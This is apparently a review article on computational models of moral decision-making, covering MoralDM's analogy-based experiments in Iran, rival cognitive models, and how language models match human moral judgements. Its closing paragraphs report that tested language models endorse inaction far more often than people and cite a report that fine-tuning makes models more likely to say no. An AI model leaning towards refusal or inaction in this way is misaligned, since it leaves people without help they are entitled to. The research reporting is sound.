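The American group was supposed to rule this out, but it was too small, with only about 12 people reading each version of the tank story. Their rate of sacrifice fell from 33 to 17 per cent when the structure changed, a difference of about two people. This 16-point drop is almost the same as the 18-point drop among Iranians. In the wrestler story, hardly any Americans chose to lose in any version, so the rate could hardly fall further.

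Dehghani reports a power calculation to address the small American sample. He estimates that with as many Americans as Iranians, the chance of finding all the differences seen among the Iranians would have been below 10 per cent for each story. This criterion is demanding, because a larger American sample could have shown the drop from the surface version to the structure version without showing every other difference.

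Some of the Americans had precedents too. The tank story reminded 18 of them of something, and 12 of these named another story from the experiment. Some of the others thought of films such as *Saving Private Ryan*. Dehghani suggests that such reminders may explain why Americans chose sacrifice more often in the tank and train stories than in the wrestler story.

### Stories or values?

Iranians may choose sacrifice because their culture values it, and tell stories about sacrifice for the same reason. Dehghani argues that this explanation wouldn't account for the link between people's choices and the structural similarities they noticed. But it could, because someone who admires sacrifice for people in need will approve of losing for the sake of a house and see less point in losing for the sake of clothes, whether or not they are thinking of Pourya Vali.

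*Foundations of morality in Iran*, a later paper by Dehghani, Atari and Graham, describes Qeirat, a set of values about guarding one's female relatives, partner, wider family and country. These values might directly affect how people judge these dilemmas, since a boy who defends his city acts on one of them even if nobody recalls Hossein's story.

In *The Role of Cultural Narratives in Moral Decision Making*, Dehghani, Sachdeva and colleagues (2009) speculate that the Americans had a nearly sacred value of their own, which was observing the rules of the game. That would explain why almost none of them would let Ali's American counterpart lose on purpose, whatever the prize money was for.

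To separate the effect of knowing a story from the effect of people's values, researchers could teach the Pourya Vali story to a random half of a group that doesn't know it, then give everyone the new dilemmas some weeks later. If the half who learned the story chose to lose more often, especially in the surface version, the story would have caused the difference.

In the experiments, Iranians readily recalled these stories when reading a new dilemma, and their choices changed with the dilemma's structure, but the experiments don't show that the recall caused the choices.

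### Putting the stories into MoralDM

Dehghani stored the three traditional stories in MoralDM's case library, each with the hero's decision, his intention and its moral value. For each new version, the rules recommended whatever benefited the hero most. The analogical module compared the new version with the traditional story, and every version was similar enough to pass the module's threshold.

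The result then depended on whether the intention behind the new choice was as worthy as the one behind the old choice. In the surface version of the wrestler story, losing so that the opponent can get married has the same moral value as losing so that he can buy a house, so the program followed the precedent instead of the rules and had Ali lose. In the structure version, the mother would spend the money on clothes. The program rated this intention less worthy, so it rejected the precedent and used the rules, and Ali won. To simulate the Americans, Dehghani removed the stories, and the program always chose what was best for the hero.

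Dehghani concludes that MoralDM distinguished between the versions and matched the Iranian results, but the results are mixed by the majority criterion he used in his earlier tests. The table gives the percentage of Iranians who chose sacrifice.

| Version | MoralDM's choice | Wrestler | Tank | Train |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surface | sacrifice | match (83%) | tie (50%) | match (83%) |
| Structure | self-interest | miss (65%) | match (32%) | miss (56%) |
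| Both | self-interest | miss (82%) | match (45%) | match (47%) |
| Values | self-interest | miss (68%) | match (30%) | – |

The program matched six of the 11 results and missed four, with one tie. A program that always chose sacrifice would get the same score. For the Americans, MoralDM matched the majority in all 11 cases, but it gave the same answer every time.

MoralDM is better at predicting where sacrifice should become less common. It distinguishes the surface version from each of the others, which gives eight comparisons across the three stories. In six of them, Iranians were significantly less likely to choose sacrifice than in the surface version. The two exceptions are the versions of the wrestler and tank stories with both changes. So the program reproduces the direction of most differences, but not how willing people were to make a sacrifice.

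MoralDM's main weakness is that it falls back on self-interest when it rejects a precedent. About two thirds of Iranians still wanted Ali to lose when the mother only wanted clothes, so they must have had some other reason, such as another story or a general approval of generosity. Dehghani explains the 82 per cent by saying that people remembered other stories, but he didn't add those stories to the case library. Adding them would have tested his explanation, although MoralDM might still have rejected them because of the clothes.

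The fallback also measures utility in an unusual way, counting only the benefit to the hero, whereas in the convoy dilemma MoralDM adds up the effects on everyone. If the fallback did the same, a farmer's choice to risk one life to save a trainload of passengers could well have the higher utility, and the program might recommend it without any story. In that case, removing the stories wouldn't make the simulated American refuse.

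The simulated American is also more selfish than the real ones. Nearly half of the Americans who read the surface version of the train story thought the man should risk his life. The simulated American's case library is empty, which poorly represents people who grew up with war films and superhero stories.

### Four of the original dilemmas in Iran

Dehghani also gave 270 Iranians four of Ritov and Baron's dilemmas and asked about their protected values as the original researchers had.

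| Dilemma | Participants with the protected value | What most of those people chose |
|---|---|---|
| Convoy (human lives) | 67% | to act (79%) |
| Dam (fish species) | 42% | to act (81%) |
| Forest | 29% | to do nothing (89%) |
| Factory (jobs) | 23% | to do nothing (85%) |

The forest and factory results follow the original pattern, in which people with a protected value prefer not to act. The convoy and dam results strongly reverse this pattern. Many of these participants explained that sacrificing a smaller group to save a larger one is justified.

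Dehghani doesn't regard this as utilitarian. He thinks utilitarian choices are made by people who don't treat the value as protected, whereas these participants held life sacred and sacrificed some lives to save more. This is a real difference in attitude, but it is hard to detect in the answers, because a participant who says that saving the larger group justifies losing the smaller one is giving the standard utilitarian reason.

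He also attributes the result to the importance of sacrifice in Iranian culture. The result may not be specific to Iran, since most of Bartels and Medin's Northwestern students with the protected value would apparently have diverted the convoy too. The contrast between Iranians and Americans depends on which American sample one uses.

To model the Iranian answers, Dehghani added a rule for what he calls the sacrificial-deontological mode. It selects an option if all of these are true:

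1. The option involves a protected value.
2. It has the highest utility.
3. It affects a kind of thing that the culture considers it moral to sacrifice.

In practice, the printed rule makes the program choose the higher total if the kind of thing affected is on an approved list, without checking whether anyone gives anything up. The list entry printed with the rule allows people to be sacrificed.

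With this rule, MoralDM matched the Iranian participants in all four dilemmas. Dehghani doesn't specify whether it matched all the participants or only those with the protected value, and four matches are weak evidence in either case.

If Dehghani means all participants, the right answer is probably to act in all four dilemmas. Most participants had no protected value in the dam, forest and factory dilemmas, and he says they chose by maximising utility. A program that always picked the option with the higher total would then match the majority in all four dilemmas without the new rule.

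If he means people with the protected value, the program has to act in two dilemmas and do nothing in the other two. It can do this if people and fish are on the approved list and forests and jobs are not. But the list would then just restate the results, with one entry for each kind of thing participants were willing to sacrifice.

Adding a rule after seeing the data is a normal way to develop a model. Here it showed that MoralDM can represent a different pattern of choices without being rebuilt. The four matches would be evidence for the rule only if the rule had also predicted something new, such as how Iranians with a protected value would answer a fifth dilemma.

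Dehghani argues that a culture's stories shape its members' choices, so MoralDM might have chosen to divert the convoy by analogy with stored Iranian stories, without a special rule. He doesn't report trying this, and it might well have failed, because Pourya Vali and the farmer risk their own status or life, while diverting the convoy kills other people. Calling both kinds of act "sacrifice" hides a difference that people may care about. Sachdeva, Iliev and colleagues (2015), in *The Role of Self-Sacrifice in Moral Dilemmas*, point out that recent theories in moral psychology have largely neglected self-sacrifice.

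### Other evidence that people compare cases

Experiments outside the MoralDM project provide better evidence that one moral case can change how people judge another. In *Transfer effects between moral dilemmas*, Wiegmann and Waldmann (2014) used two dilemmas about a runaway train. In Push, someone can save three people only by throwing a heavy person off a bridge into the train's path. In Switch, someone can redirect the train onto a track where it will kill one person. Participants rated whether to act on a scale from 1 (certainly not) to 6 (certainly).

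Switch got an average rating of 4.40 when people judged it first, but 3.51 when they had just judged Push. Judging Switch first barely changed the rating for Push, which averaged 2.40 when it came first and 2.45 when it followed Switch.

Wiegmann and Waldmann explain this by the causal structure of the two cases. In Switch, redirecting the train has two separate effects, saving three people and killing one, so a person can focus on either. In Push, the death comes first and brings about the rescue, so people can't think about the rescue without also thinking about the death. Judging Push first draws attention to the killing, and people can then see Switch as a killing too. Judging Switch first draws attention to the rescue, but people can't focus on the rescue alone when they turn to Push.

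They also tested whether surface similarity could produce the effect. In a dilemma that looks very much like Push, someone shoves three people off the track, and the train then kills one person further along. Judging either dilemma first did not change ratings of the other. But ratings did shift between dilemmas about a burning house, a shark and poisonous fumes when their causal structures allowed it.

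This supports the claim that people align cases by their causal relations, as SME does. But the one-way effect is a problem for MoralDM. None of its published tests for accepting a precedent is designed to let Push influence Switch but not the reverse. The 2015 version would probably reject the precedent in both directions, because harm is a means in Push and a side effect in Switch. MoralDM also either applies the old decision or does not, whereas a precedent moved people's average rating by less than one point.

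Pedersen, Moore and colleagues (2026) propose that people can also come to see a neutral action as wrong by comparing it with an immoral one. The preprint, *Moralization by Analogy*, describes two studies with 292 and 234 participants, who judged neutral actions alongside either an analogous immoral action or an unrelated one. The analogy made the neutral action seem worse only if participants found the two actions comparable and strongly condemned the immoral one. When they thought the analogy was poor, they judged the neutral action less harshly than the control group did. MoralDM can reject a poor precedent, but it has no way for that precedent to push its judgement in the opposite direction.

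Cases can change people's principles as well. Horne, Powell and Hummel (2015), in *A Single Counterexample Leads to Moral Belief Revision*, asked participants about killing one patient and using the organs to save several others, which nearly everyone rejects. They then agreed less than a control group with the principle that one should always do whatever is necessary to save the most lives. The difference remained about six hours later, although only 67 of the 195 participants returned. MoralDM can store new cases, but they never change its rules.

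*Moral decision-making 'on the fly'* (2025) describes two experiments in which participants learned new moral rules by having their decisions corrected. Their preferences shifted towards a new rule when applying it led to utilitarian choices. MoralDM also learns from decisions that someone has marked as correct, but it doesn't favour lessons that lead to utilitarian choices.

People are far less reliable than the program at treating similar cases alike. In the main experiment in *Fallible but improvable* (2026), 1313 people judged five pairs of morally equivalent cases. On the first attempt, they judged the two cases differently in 62 per cent of the pairs. This measure was strict. It counted a one-point difference on a six-point scale as inconsistent, and the average difference was only about one point. When participants judged the cases again, they fully resolved 46 per cent of the inconsistencies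 and left 30 per cent unchanged.

Participants' total inconsistency fell by 23 per cent when they saw the cases again on separate screens, and by 38 per cent when each pair appeared together. So people try to treat like cases alike, but often only when they can see the likeness. MoralDM always compares each new dilemma with its stored cases, so it is a better model of someone who has been shown the relevant precedent than of someone who has to think of it unprompted.

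Other people may supply the missing comparison. *Do people better recognize inconsistencies in others' moral judgments than their own?* (Luptakova, Galizzi and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments, with 814 and 1623 people in the UK, in which participants noticed inconsistency more often in other people's judgements than in their own. They spent longer checking other people's answers, but this explained only a small part of the difference. The result fits the idea that people compare cases mainly to argue with one another, whereas MoralDM models a person deciding alone.

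## How do other cognitive models explain the same judgements?

Most alternatives to MoralDM derive a judgement without precedents, using rules about intended harm, weights on different people's interests, or what the people affected would agree to. Several also predict what share of people will accept an action, whereas MoralDM returns a single choice. Their developers tested them on dilemmas about runaway trolleys, self-driving cars and overfished lakes, but the published rules and formulas also imply answers to the convoy and bomb dilemmas.

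### Rules about intended harm

John Mikhail's *Universal moral grammar* (2007) borrows its approach from linguistics. Noam Chomsky attributes unconscious rules of grammar to speakers, and Mikhail attributes unconscious moral rules to people who judge new cases quickly and confidently. Bucciarelli, Khemlani and Johnson-Laird (2008), in *The psychology of moral reasoning*, describe two of these rules. One prohibits intentional battery, a legal term for harmful contact. The other is a legal version of the doctrine of double effect, which can permit an otherwise prohibited act under these conditions:

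- The person does not directly intend the prohibited act itself.
- The person directly intends the good effects but not the bad ones.
- The good effects outweigh the bad ones.
- No morally preferable alternative is available.

The usual evidence is a pair of dilemmas about a trolley that is about to kill five people. In one study, 90 per cent of participants would allow a bystander to switch the trolley onto a side track, where it would kill one person. Only 10 per cent would allow the bystander to shove a man in front of the trolley.

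The rules give the majority's answer to both bomb dilemmas, because only throwing a guest onto the bomb uses battery as a means. They also permit diverting the trucks in the convoy dilemma, because the 100 deaths are a side effect and the original wording excludes aeroplanes as an alternative. The 63 per cent who left the convoy alone don't contradict the rules, since people can decline an act they consider permissible, but the rules don't explain why most people would decline.

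Bucciarelli and colleagues object that the theory is hard to test because its supporters have formulated so few rules. They add that the trolley results also fit other explanations, including Waldmann and Dieterich's distinction between acting on the threat and acting on a victim.

Joshua Greene's dual-process theory explains the trolley pair by emotion. The thought of shoving a man triggers an automatic aversion that the thought of flipping a switch does not, so people are freer to count lives in the switch case. The theory also fits the bomb pair, but not the convoy, where most participants reportedly refused to order the trucks to another camp even though doing so is at least as impersonal as flipping a switch. *A Conceptual and Computational Model of Moral Decision Making* (Wallach, Franklin and Allen, 2010) describes how LIDA, a general computer model of human cognition, could combine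 reasoning in moral decisions with emotion, which MoralDM leaves out.

### Working out what someone intended

Because one act often has several effects, rules about intention are useful only if people can tell which effects somebody intended. Levine, Mikhail and Leslie (2018), in *Presumed Innocent?*, write that many theories of moral judgement ignore this problem or assume a solution without evidence. Kleiman-Weiner, Gerstenberg and colleagues (2015), in *Inference of Intention and Permissibility in Moral Decision Making*, offer a way to calculate which effects a person intended.

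Their model represents a dilemma as a diagram of possible actions, their effects and how much the decision-maker values each effect. It finds the best plan, then removes effects from the diagram and checks whether the best plan changes. If the decision-maker would still divert the trolley without the death on the side track, that death is a side effect. Without the five people on the main track, the decision-maker would not divert the trolley, so saving them is intended.

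An observer also has to consider that the person might want to kill someone. The model assigns this a low initial probability and updates it with Bayes' rule based on the person's action. With the published settings, and ignoring a small penalty that the model applies to acting, the probability that the person intended harm is about 8 per cent if they switch a trolley away from five people and onto one. It is about 49 per cent if they switch it away from one person and onto five, because well-meaning people would rarely do that.

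The model then predicts how likely people are to call the action permissible:

permissible = 0.8 × *A* + 0.2 × *B*

*A* is 1/(1 + e^(−7(0.3 − *h*))), where *h* is the chance that the person intended harm. *B* is 1/(1 + e^(−0.3*d*)), where *d* is the number of lives saved minus the number lost.

Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues tested this with 100 online participants and 11 arrangements of people on the two tracks. Each track held one, two or five strangers, or the brother of the man at the switch. Participants judged whether switching the trolley was permissible, what the man intended and whether he valued loved ones more than strangers. The model's predictions correlated at 0.97 with the average answers. The model had five adjustable settings, including one that let a brother count as much as 30 strangers, and a version with three settings reached 0.95. Both figures measure fit to the same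 11 arrangements, so they are not evidence that the model can predict judgements about new ones.

Applying the formula to the convoy and bomb dilemmas gives these results:

| Action | Chance that the person intended harm | Predicted share who call it permissible |
|---|---|---|
| Diverting the convoy | 7% | 87% |
| Throwing the bomb onto the patio | 7% | 85% |
| Throwing a guest onto the bomb | 100% | 19% |

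The last row depends on the assumption that using the guest's body to absorb the blast counts as intended harm, even if the guest's death does not. On that assumption, the model clearly separates the two bomb dilemmas. It has the same difficulty with the convoy as Mikhail's rules do.

The model does worse on Waldmann and Dieterich's looping track. The plan works only if the train hits the smaller bus, so the model treats the hit as intended. It predicts that about 84 per cent of people would accept sending the train onto the ordinary side track and 19 per cent would accept the loop. Students gave the two almost the same rating. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues cite other research in which people judged the loop less permissible. The direction of the prediction may therefore be right for some samples, but a gap this large is doubtful.

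### Learning how much each person counts

*Learning a commonsense moral theory* (Kleiman-Weiner, Saxe and Tenenbaum, 2017) describes a person's morality as a set of weights on principles such as favouring relatives or treating everyone equally. In the model, children infer other people's weights from a few choices those people make. They then move their own weights towards those of people they care about, and try to make them consistent with their feelings about particular individuals. Someone who becomes fond of one member of a distrusted group may therefore come to value the whole group more.

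In this respect the theory goes further than MoralDM, whose rules never change with experience. However, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues explored the 2017 model through simulations, so it hasn't been shown to match human answers as the 2015 model has.

*A Computational Model of Commonsense Moral Decision Making* (Kim, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2018) applied the idea to real choices from the Moral Machine, a website where visitors decide whom a self-driving car with failed brakes should kill. The model describes each outcome by features of the people it saves, such as how many are old or are doctors, and gives each respondent a weight for each feature. If *U* is the weighted total for swerving minus the total for staying on course, the chance that the respondent chooses to swerve is 1/(1 + e^(−*U*)).

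Eight choices are too few to estimate 18 weights. The model therefore assumes that a respondent's weights resemble those of other people in the same group, and that some weights tend to be correlated, such as those for babies and pregnant women. Kim and colleagues trained it on eight choices from each respondent and tested it on the other five. Its predictions improved as they increased the number of respondents from 4 to 128, while those of a version that treated each respondent in isolation did not.

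The model also predicts which choices are difficult. In 22,451 choices by 1,727 Americans, people took longer when the estimated chance of swerving was close to 50 per cent. A program that returns only "act" or "don't act" can't make this prediction.

### Using a neural network to find what is missing

In *Scaling up Psychology via Scientific Regret Minimization*, Agrawal, Peterson and Griffiths (2019) used 15.2 million Moral Machine choices between two groups of pedestrians. Their "hybrid" model gives each group a value by adding a weight for every person or animal in it. It then subtracts one penalty if saving the group requires the car to swerve and another if the group is crossing illegally.

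The dilemmas where this model was furthest from people's answers would not have reliably shown what it lacked, because recorded answers contain noise. The average squared gap between answers and predictions is the average of (*f* − *g*)² plus σ², where *f* is the true tendency to choose an option, *g* is the model's prediction and σ² is the variance of the noise. With enough dilemmas, the largest gaps are mostly noise.

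In the most extreme case, 99.4 per cent of 649 respondents apparently chose to kill four people to save a dog and three cats. In 44 similar dilemmas, only 11 to 26 per cent made a similar choice.

Agrawal and colleagues therefore trained a neural network on the same choices and compared the hybrid model with the network's predictions instead of the raw answers. The network has no theory of morality, but with enough data it averages out much of the noise. The biggest disagreements involved a car heading for a person who was crossing illegally, with an animal crossing legally on the other side. The hybrid model summed its two penalties and often predicted that respondents would let the car kill the person, while most chose to swerve. The researchers added a principle of saving people before animals, then repeated the process to add principles about age, sex and combinations of features.

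| Model | Choices predicted correctly |
|---|---|
| Two penalties only | 63.0% |
| Weights for people and animals only | 71.9% |
| Hybrid of both | 75.6% |
| Hybrid with the added principles | 76.8% |
| Neural network | 76.8% |
| Looking up how people answered each dilemma | 80.4% |

The first five rows show results for choices kept out of training. The last row is an upper limit calculated from the answers. Because people disagree, a program that always predicted the majority answer would still get about a fifth of individual choices wrong. MoralDM's score under the majority criterion therefore can't be compared with these percentages.

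The added principles raised accuracy by only 1.2 percentage points. They were mainly useful for suggesting effects to look for, three of which Agrawal and colleagues tested in new, preregistered experiments. In one, participants choosing between a person and a dog saved criminals 11 to 28 per cent less often than other people. In another, participants tended to excuse children for crossing illegally, but less so when an adult was with them. Three of the four differences predicted in that experiment were significant. These experiments are better evidence than a high score on old data because the predictions could have failed.

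The hybrid model would divert the convoy unless the penalty for acting were worth more than 900 lives. A penalty that large would have strange consequences. To match someone who would divert the convoy if this caused 300 deaths but not if it caused 301, the model needs a penalty worth about 700 lives. With that penalty, it would also predict that the person would refuse to cause one death to save 600 people. The model would describe this person better if it multiplied the weight of each death they cause instead of subtracting a fixed amount.

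The model also can't distinguish between the two bomb dilemmas, because in both somebody acts, one person dies and nine live. The Moral Machine never varied whether a victim's death was a means or a side effect, so a model couldn't learn that difference even from millions of the choices people made in it.

### What if everyone felt free to do it?

Some acts seem wrong even though they neither harm anyone nor break a rule. Levine, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2020), in *The logic of universalization guides moral judgment*, asked people about John, who fishes on a lake with 20 holidaymakers. A powerful new hook would let him catch more, but the fish will die out if more than seven people use it. John knows that nobody else will use the hook, so his using it would do no damage.

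According to the universalisation model, people ask what would happen if everyone felt free to do the same. It predicts the chance that someone finds the act acceptable as:

1/(1 + e^(τ(*U*(0) − *U*(*n*)) + β))

Here *n* is the number of people who would use the hook if they felt free to, and *U* is the total welfare that results when a given number use it. The setting τ controls how much the difference in welfare matters, and β is a general leaning towards acceptance or rejection.

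When no one else wanted the hook, 76 per cent of participants thought it was acceptable for John to use it. Only 44 per cent did when everyone else wanted it but had decided not to use it out of concern for the fish. In a second experiment, everyone else was interested in the hook but committed to traditional fishing. Here, 51 per cent of participants found John's act acceptable if widespread use of the hook would destroy the fish, and 93 per cent did if it would not.

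MoralDM adds up what each option actually causes, so it should classify John's use of the hook as acceptable in all four situations. This would match the majority judgement in three of them. The 42-point difference in the second experiment would not affect its score, because the majority accepted the act both times.

When Levine and colleagues asked each participant about several levels of interest in the hook, 55 per cent always accepted John's act and 18 per cent always rejected it. The other 27 per cent changed their answers, mostly at the point where the fish population would begin to suffer. Universalisation thus seems to describe a minority of participants, and a model that predicts only the majority's answer would miss them.

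Levine and colleagues don't claim that people judge every dilemma this way, and the convoy dilemma shows why the model needs a limited scope. If everyone felt free to redirect aid to where it saved the most lives, more people might survive, but no camp could rely on a promised delivery. The formula needs a value for each outcome, and the dilemma doesn't supply those values.

### What would the people affected agree to?

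Universalisation is also part of a broader theory, resource-rational contractualism. Contractualism is the view that morality consists of what people would agree to for their mutual benefit. Le Pargneux (2025), in *Contractualist Moral Cognition*, explains that people can't negotiate every decision, so the theory predicts that they will use substitutes that take less effort. They may imagine the negotiation, which psychologists call virtual bargaining, or add up harms and benefits. Following a rule or a precedent takes even less effort.

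These substitutes include all the main parts of MoralDM: outcomes, rules and earlier cases. The theory could also explain when people switch between them, which is set by a fixed procedure in MoralDM. It predicts that people will rely on a precedent when thinking takes a lot of effort, and reconsider it when circumstances have changed enough for a new agreement to benefit everyone.

The theory's answer to the convoy dilemma depends on which negotiation people imagine. If the 1100 refugees had to agree before learning which camp they would be in, each would have a 10 in 11 chance of being in the larger one, so they should agree to divert the trucks. If they already know, the 100 people in the first camp have no reason to agree. Some contractualist models use the Nash bargaining solution, which multiplies each side's gains relative to having no agreement. Without an agreement, the convoy continues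 to the first camp, so the people there can't gain from diverting it. That would explain the majority's reported refusal, but only if researchers had independent evidence that people imagine a negotiation in which the refugees already know their camps.

*Bounded Morality* (2026) treats moral theories as computations with limited resources. Its formula for contractualism scores each option by the welfare of whoever fares worst under it. If every death counts as an equal loss, the two options in the convoy dilemma tie, because someone dies whether or not the convoy changes course. The options in both bomb dilemmas tie for the same reason, and changing how many people die would not break the ties.

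*A Contractualist Argumentation Framework for Moral Decision-Making* (2026) represents virtual bargaining as an exchange of reasons that individuals could give on their own behalf. A guest could object both to dying and to being used as a shield, while the person on the patio could object only to dying. This difference might let the framework distinguish the bomb dilemmas, but someone would have to supply the objection to being used as a shield and decide how strong it is. This work also has purposes beyond reproducing survey answers. The framework is intended for applications such as social robots and chatbots, and *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment* (2025) also proposes contractualism as a guide for AI.

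### What analogy offers in return

The models fitted to the Moral Machine use a fixed list of features. If a new dilemma depends on something outside the list, such as who is thrown at what, a researcher has to add a feature and collect more choices. SME can compare such relations directly because they are part of each case's description. This advantage is smaller in practice because Blass and Forbus gave their program the distinction between means and side effects in advance.

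Analogy also needs few examples, which is an advantage mainly over neural networks. One suitable precedent was usually enough in the 2015 experiment, whereas Agrawal and colleagues' neural network did poorly until it had a lot of data. But their simpler models with fixed weights also did well on small samples, and Kim and colleagues' model needed only eight choices from each person, together with other people's choices.

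The improved hybrid model lists every principle and its weight, so people can inspect it as easily as they can inspect a precedent. They can challenge a precedent by pointing to a relevant difference between that case and the new one, much as people do in ordinary moral arguments, but to argue that a weight is too high, they have to show that it predicts other choices badly.

### Putting the models on the same dilemmas

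None of these experiments compares a model with MoralDM. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues compared their 2015 model with versions that used only intentions or only the number of lives. Levine and colleagues compared theirs with simple models based on outcomes, rules or norms, and the Moral Machine studies used other statistical models for comparison.

The table shows what three of the models imply for dilemmas that MoralDM's builders used or could have used. For the hybrid model, the penalty for acting is assumed to be worth fewer lives than the action saves. For the intention model, an action counts as chosen if the model predicts that most people would permit it.

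| Should someone do this? | Human answers | MoralDM | Inferred intentions | Hybrid weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Divert the convoy | mostly no, in the original study | no | yes | yes |
| Throw the bomb onto the patio | lean towards yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Throw a guest onto the bomb | lean towards no | no | no | yes |
| Send the train onto the looping track | lean towards yes | probably no | no | yes |

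MoralDM has the fewest misses, but its builders designed its rules and encodings with the first three dilemmas in mind.

A fair comparison would need many more dilemmas and would vary the numbers at stake separately from the causal structure. Participants would have to answer the same question throughout, since "Is it permissible?" and "Would you do it?" can have different answers. People who don't know the results should write the descriptions that each model receives. The researchers would fit all the adjustable values to some dilemmas and score the models on others, using every participant's answer instead of the majority's. The comparison should also include a program that always does nothing.

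MoralDM would also have to predict what share of people choose each option. Researchers could run it many times with different case libraries, as Dehghani and colleagues did with their 254 selections of precedents, and treat each library as one person's experience. If 60 per cent of the libraries led it to leave the convoy alone, it would predict that 60 per cent of participants would do so. This would also test the idea that people disagree about a dilemma partly because they remember different cases.

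## How closely do language models match human moral judgements, and do they reason by analogy?

Asking a language model the same question repeatedly can produce different answers, so it can predict what share of people will choose each option without a set of case libraries. Recent models usually agree with the majority, but they are worse at reproducing how divided people are, and some change their answers when only the form of the question changes.

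### How a language model reaches a verdict

A language model calculates a probability for every token (a word or part of a word) that could come next in a text. If someone asks whether to divert the convoy, it might give "No" a probability of 0.7 and "Yes" 0.3. The software then picks a token, often at random in proportion to these probabilities. Developers first set the model's billions of numerical weights by training it to predict huge amounts of text, then train it further to give answers that people rate highly. Many recent models write out some reasoning before the verdict, and this text changes the probabilities.

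A language model does not look up a solved case or calculate a utility when it judges a dilemma, unless it writes such a step into its reasoning. Past discussions of dilemmas have shaped its weights, but nobody can say which discussion determined a particular answer. The weights do capture some moral distinctions. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) cites evidence that a simple classifier can detect moral categories in the activity of a model's middle layers. It also cites gaps between the principles models state and their judgements of concrete cases.

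A dilemma may also have appeared in a model's training text. *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) gives this as a reason to avoid trolley problems, which people have discussed widely online, and to use newer dilemmas from the MoralChoice collection. MoralChoice dates from 2023, so recent models may have been trained on it too. *Comparing AI and human moral reasoning* gave ChatGPT and Claude Sonnet dilemmas from psychology studies in their exact original wording. This makes the comparison with human participants fair, since they read the same words, but a model could answer some of the published dilemmas from memory.

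### Matching the majority

Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar surveyed 69 papers from 2020 to 2025 that evaluate the ethical competence of language models. They found that the evaluations focus mainly on whether models match human judgements of carefully chosen scenarios. This test is close to the majority criterion used for MoralDM.

*Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment* (Jiang, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) describes Delphi, a language model trained specifically to make moral judgements. The researchers trained it on 1.7 million judgements of everyday situations, mostly from educated white Americans. On situations kept out of training, Delphi matched the human label 92.8 per cent of the time. Its judgements also change with context. It classifies killing a bear as wrong, killing a bear to save a child as okay, and killing a bear to please a child as wrong.

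GPT-4, a model from 2023, scored 79.5 per cent on the same kind of test, but it received no examples. The older GPT-3 rose from 60.2 to 82.8 per cent when its prompt included examples, so part of Delphi's lead probably came from having learned how the annotators used their labels. The comparison is therefore weak evidence about current models.

In *Agreement Is Not Alignment*, Machidon, Centa Strahovnik and colleagues (2026) tested newer language models on 500 short moral questions selected from an existing benchmark. Three people answered each question and gave reasons. Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and ChatGPT 5.2 matched the majority answer on 88 to 89 per cent of questions. Two human annotators agreed with each other 88 per cent of the time, although the majority answer of three people varies less than one person's answer.

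For some questions, people and models also chose their reasons from a fixed list, and the table shows how much those reasons overlapped. For moral principles, overlap is the number of principles that both chose divided by the number that either chose. For questions about justice, it is the share of pairs that chose the same reason.

| Reasons compared | Two people | A person and a model | Two frontier models |
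|---|---|---|---|
| Principles, everyday wrongs | 0.42 | 0.35 | 0.69 |
| Principles, excuses for not doing a duty | 0.27 | 0.24 | 0.48 |
| Reason, questions about justice | 0.73 | 0.65 | 0.76 |

Machidon and colleagues rightly conclude that agreement on verdicts can hide differences in moral grounds. But people also disagree about reasons, and models differ from people only a little more than people differ from one another. The models' similarity to one another is more striking, and it makes answers from several models a poor substitute for answers from several people.

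### Matching the spread of answers

Russo, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *The Pluralistic Moral Gap*, compared whole distributions of answers. They collected posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and commenters judge whether the writer behaved acceptably. Because models train on Reddit, the researchers used posts from the second half of 2024, after the GPT models' training cut-off, and had GPT-4o-mini rewrite them. They kept only the 7.2 per cent that GPT-4o-mini never identified as coming from the forum, which left 1,618 dilemmas with 51,776 human judgements.

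The researchers asked each model about a dilemma as many times as there were human judgements, then compared the shares of "acceptable" answers. If 60 per cent of the human judgements and 90 per cent of a model's answers are "acceptable", the gap is 0.30. The best single models, including GPT-4o-mini, o1 and o3-mini, had an average gap of 0.25, compared with 0.28 for Claude models and 0.22 for a panel that combined ten models.

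Two very simple programs show how weak these results are. One always predicts that half of people will accept the behaviour. The other is given the majority's answer to every dilemma and predicts that everyone will give it. Russo and colleagues report that agreement on their dilemmas was spread almost evenly from a 50–50 split to complete consensus, so both programs would have an average gap of about 0.25.

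| Prediction | Average gap, all dilemmas | Gap where people were most divided |
|---|---|---|
| Always half | about 0.25 | about 0.05 |
| Everyone agrees with the majority | about 0.25 | about 0.45 |
| GPT models | 0.25 | 0.34 |
| Panel of models | 0.22 | about 0.30 |

So a program could match the majority answer on every dilemma, as MoralDM is designed to do, and still predict the spread of answers no better than a program that has no information about the dilemmas. The GPT models did well where people agreed, but where people were divided they often gave the same answer repeatedly, usually "acceptable". *The moral machine experiment on large language models* (Takemoto, 2024) found a similar difference in older models. GPT-3.5, GPT-4, PaLM 2 and Llama 2 broadly shared people's preference for saving more lives, but the results suggested that the models were more uncompromising.

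The models also drew on a narrower range of values than people did. Their ten most common values, such as autonomy and care, made up 81.6 per cent of all the values they mentioned, compared with 35.2 per cent for people's ten most common. To widen the range, Russo and colleagues developed Dynamic Moral Profiling. For each answer, it draws a random set of values, weighted by how often people mention them in dilemmas on that topic, and prompts the model to reason from them. This improved alignment with human judgements by 64.3 per cent.

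Dynamic Moral Profiling attributes disagreement to people weighing different values. Researchers could replace the values in each prompt with a random selection of solved dilemmas, much as they could run MoralDM with different case libraries.

### The same dilemma in another form

A model that reproduces human judgement should give the same answer when only the wording changes. Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025), in *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*, tested GPT-4-turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Llama 3.1-Instruct. Dolan (2025), in *New research reveals hidden biases in AI’s moral advice*, describes their four studies. In the first, 285 Americans and the four models answered 13 moral dilemmas and 9 problems that set self-interest against the good of a group.

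In the moral dilemmas, the models endorsed inaction more often than people did. 404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For ‘Good’ Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No* reports that, in the group problems, people chose the altruistic option about half the time, whether or not it required them to act. The models also chose it about half the time when it required action, but 99.25 per cent of the time when it required doing nothing.

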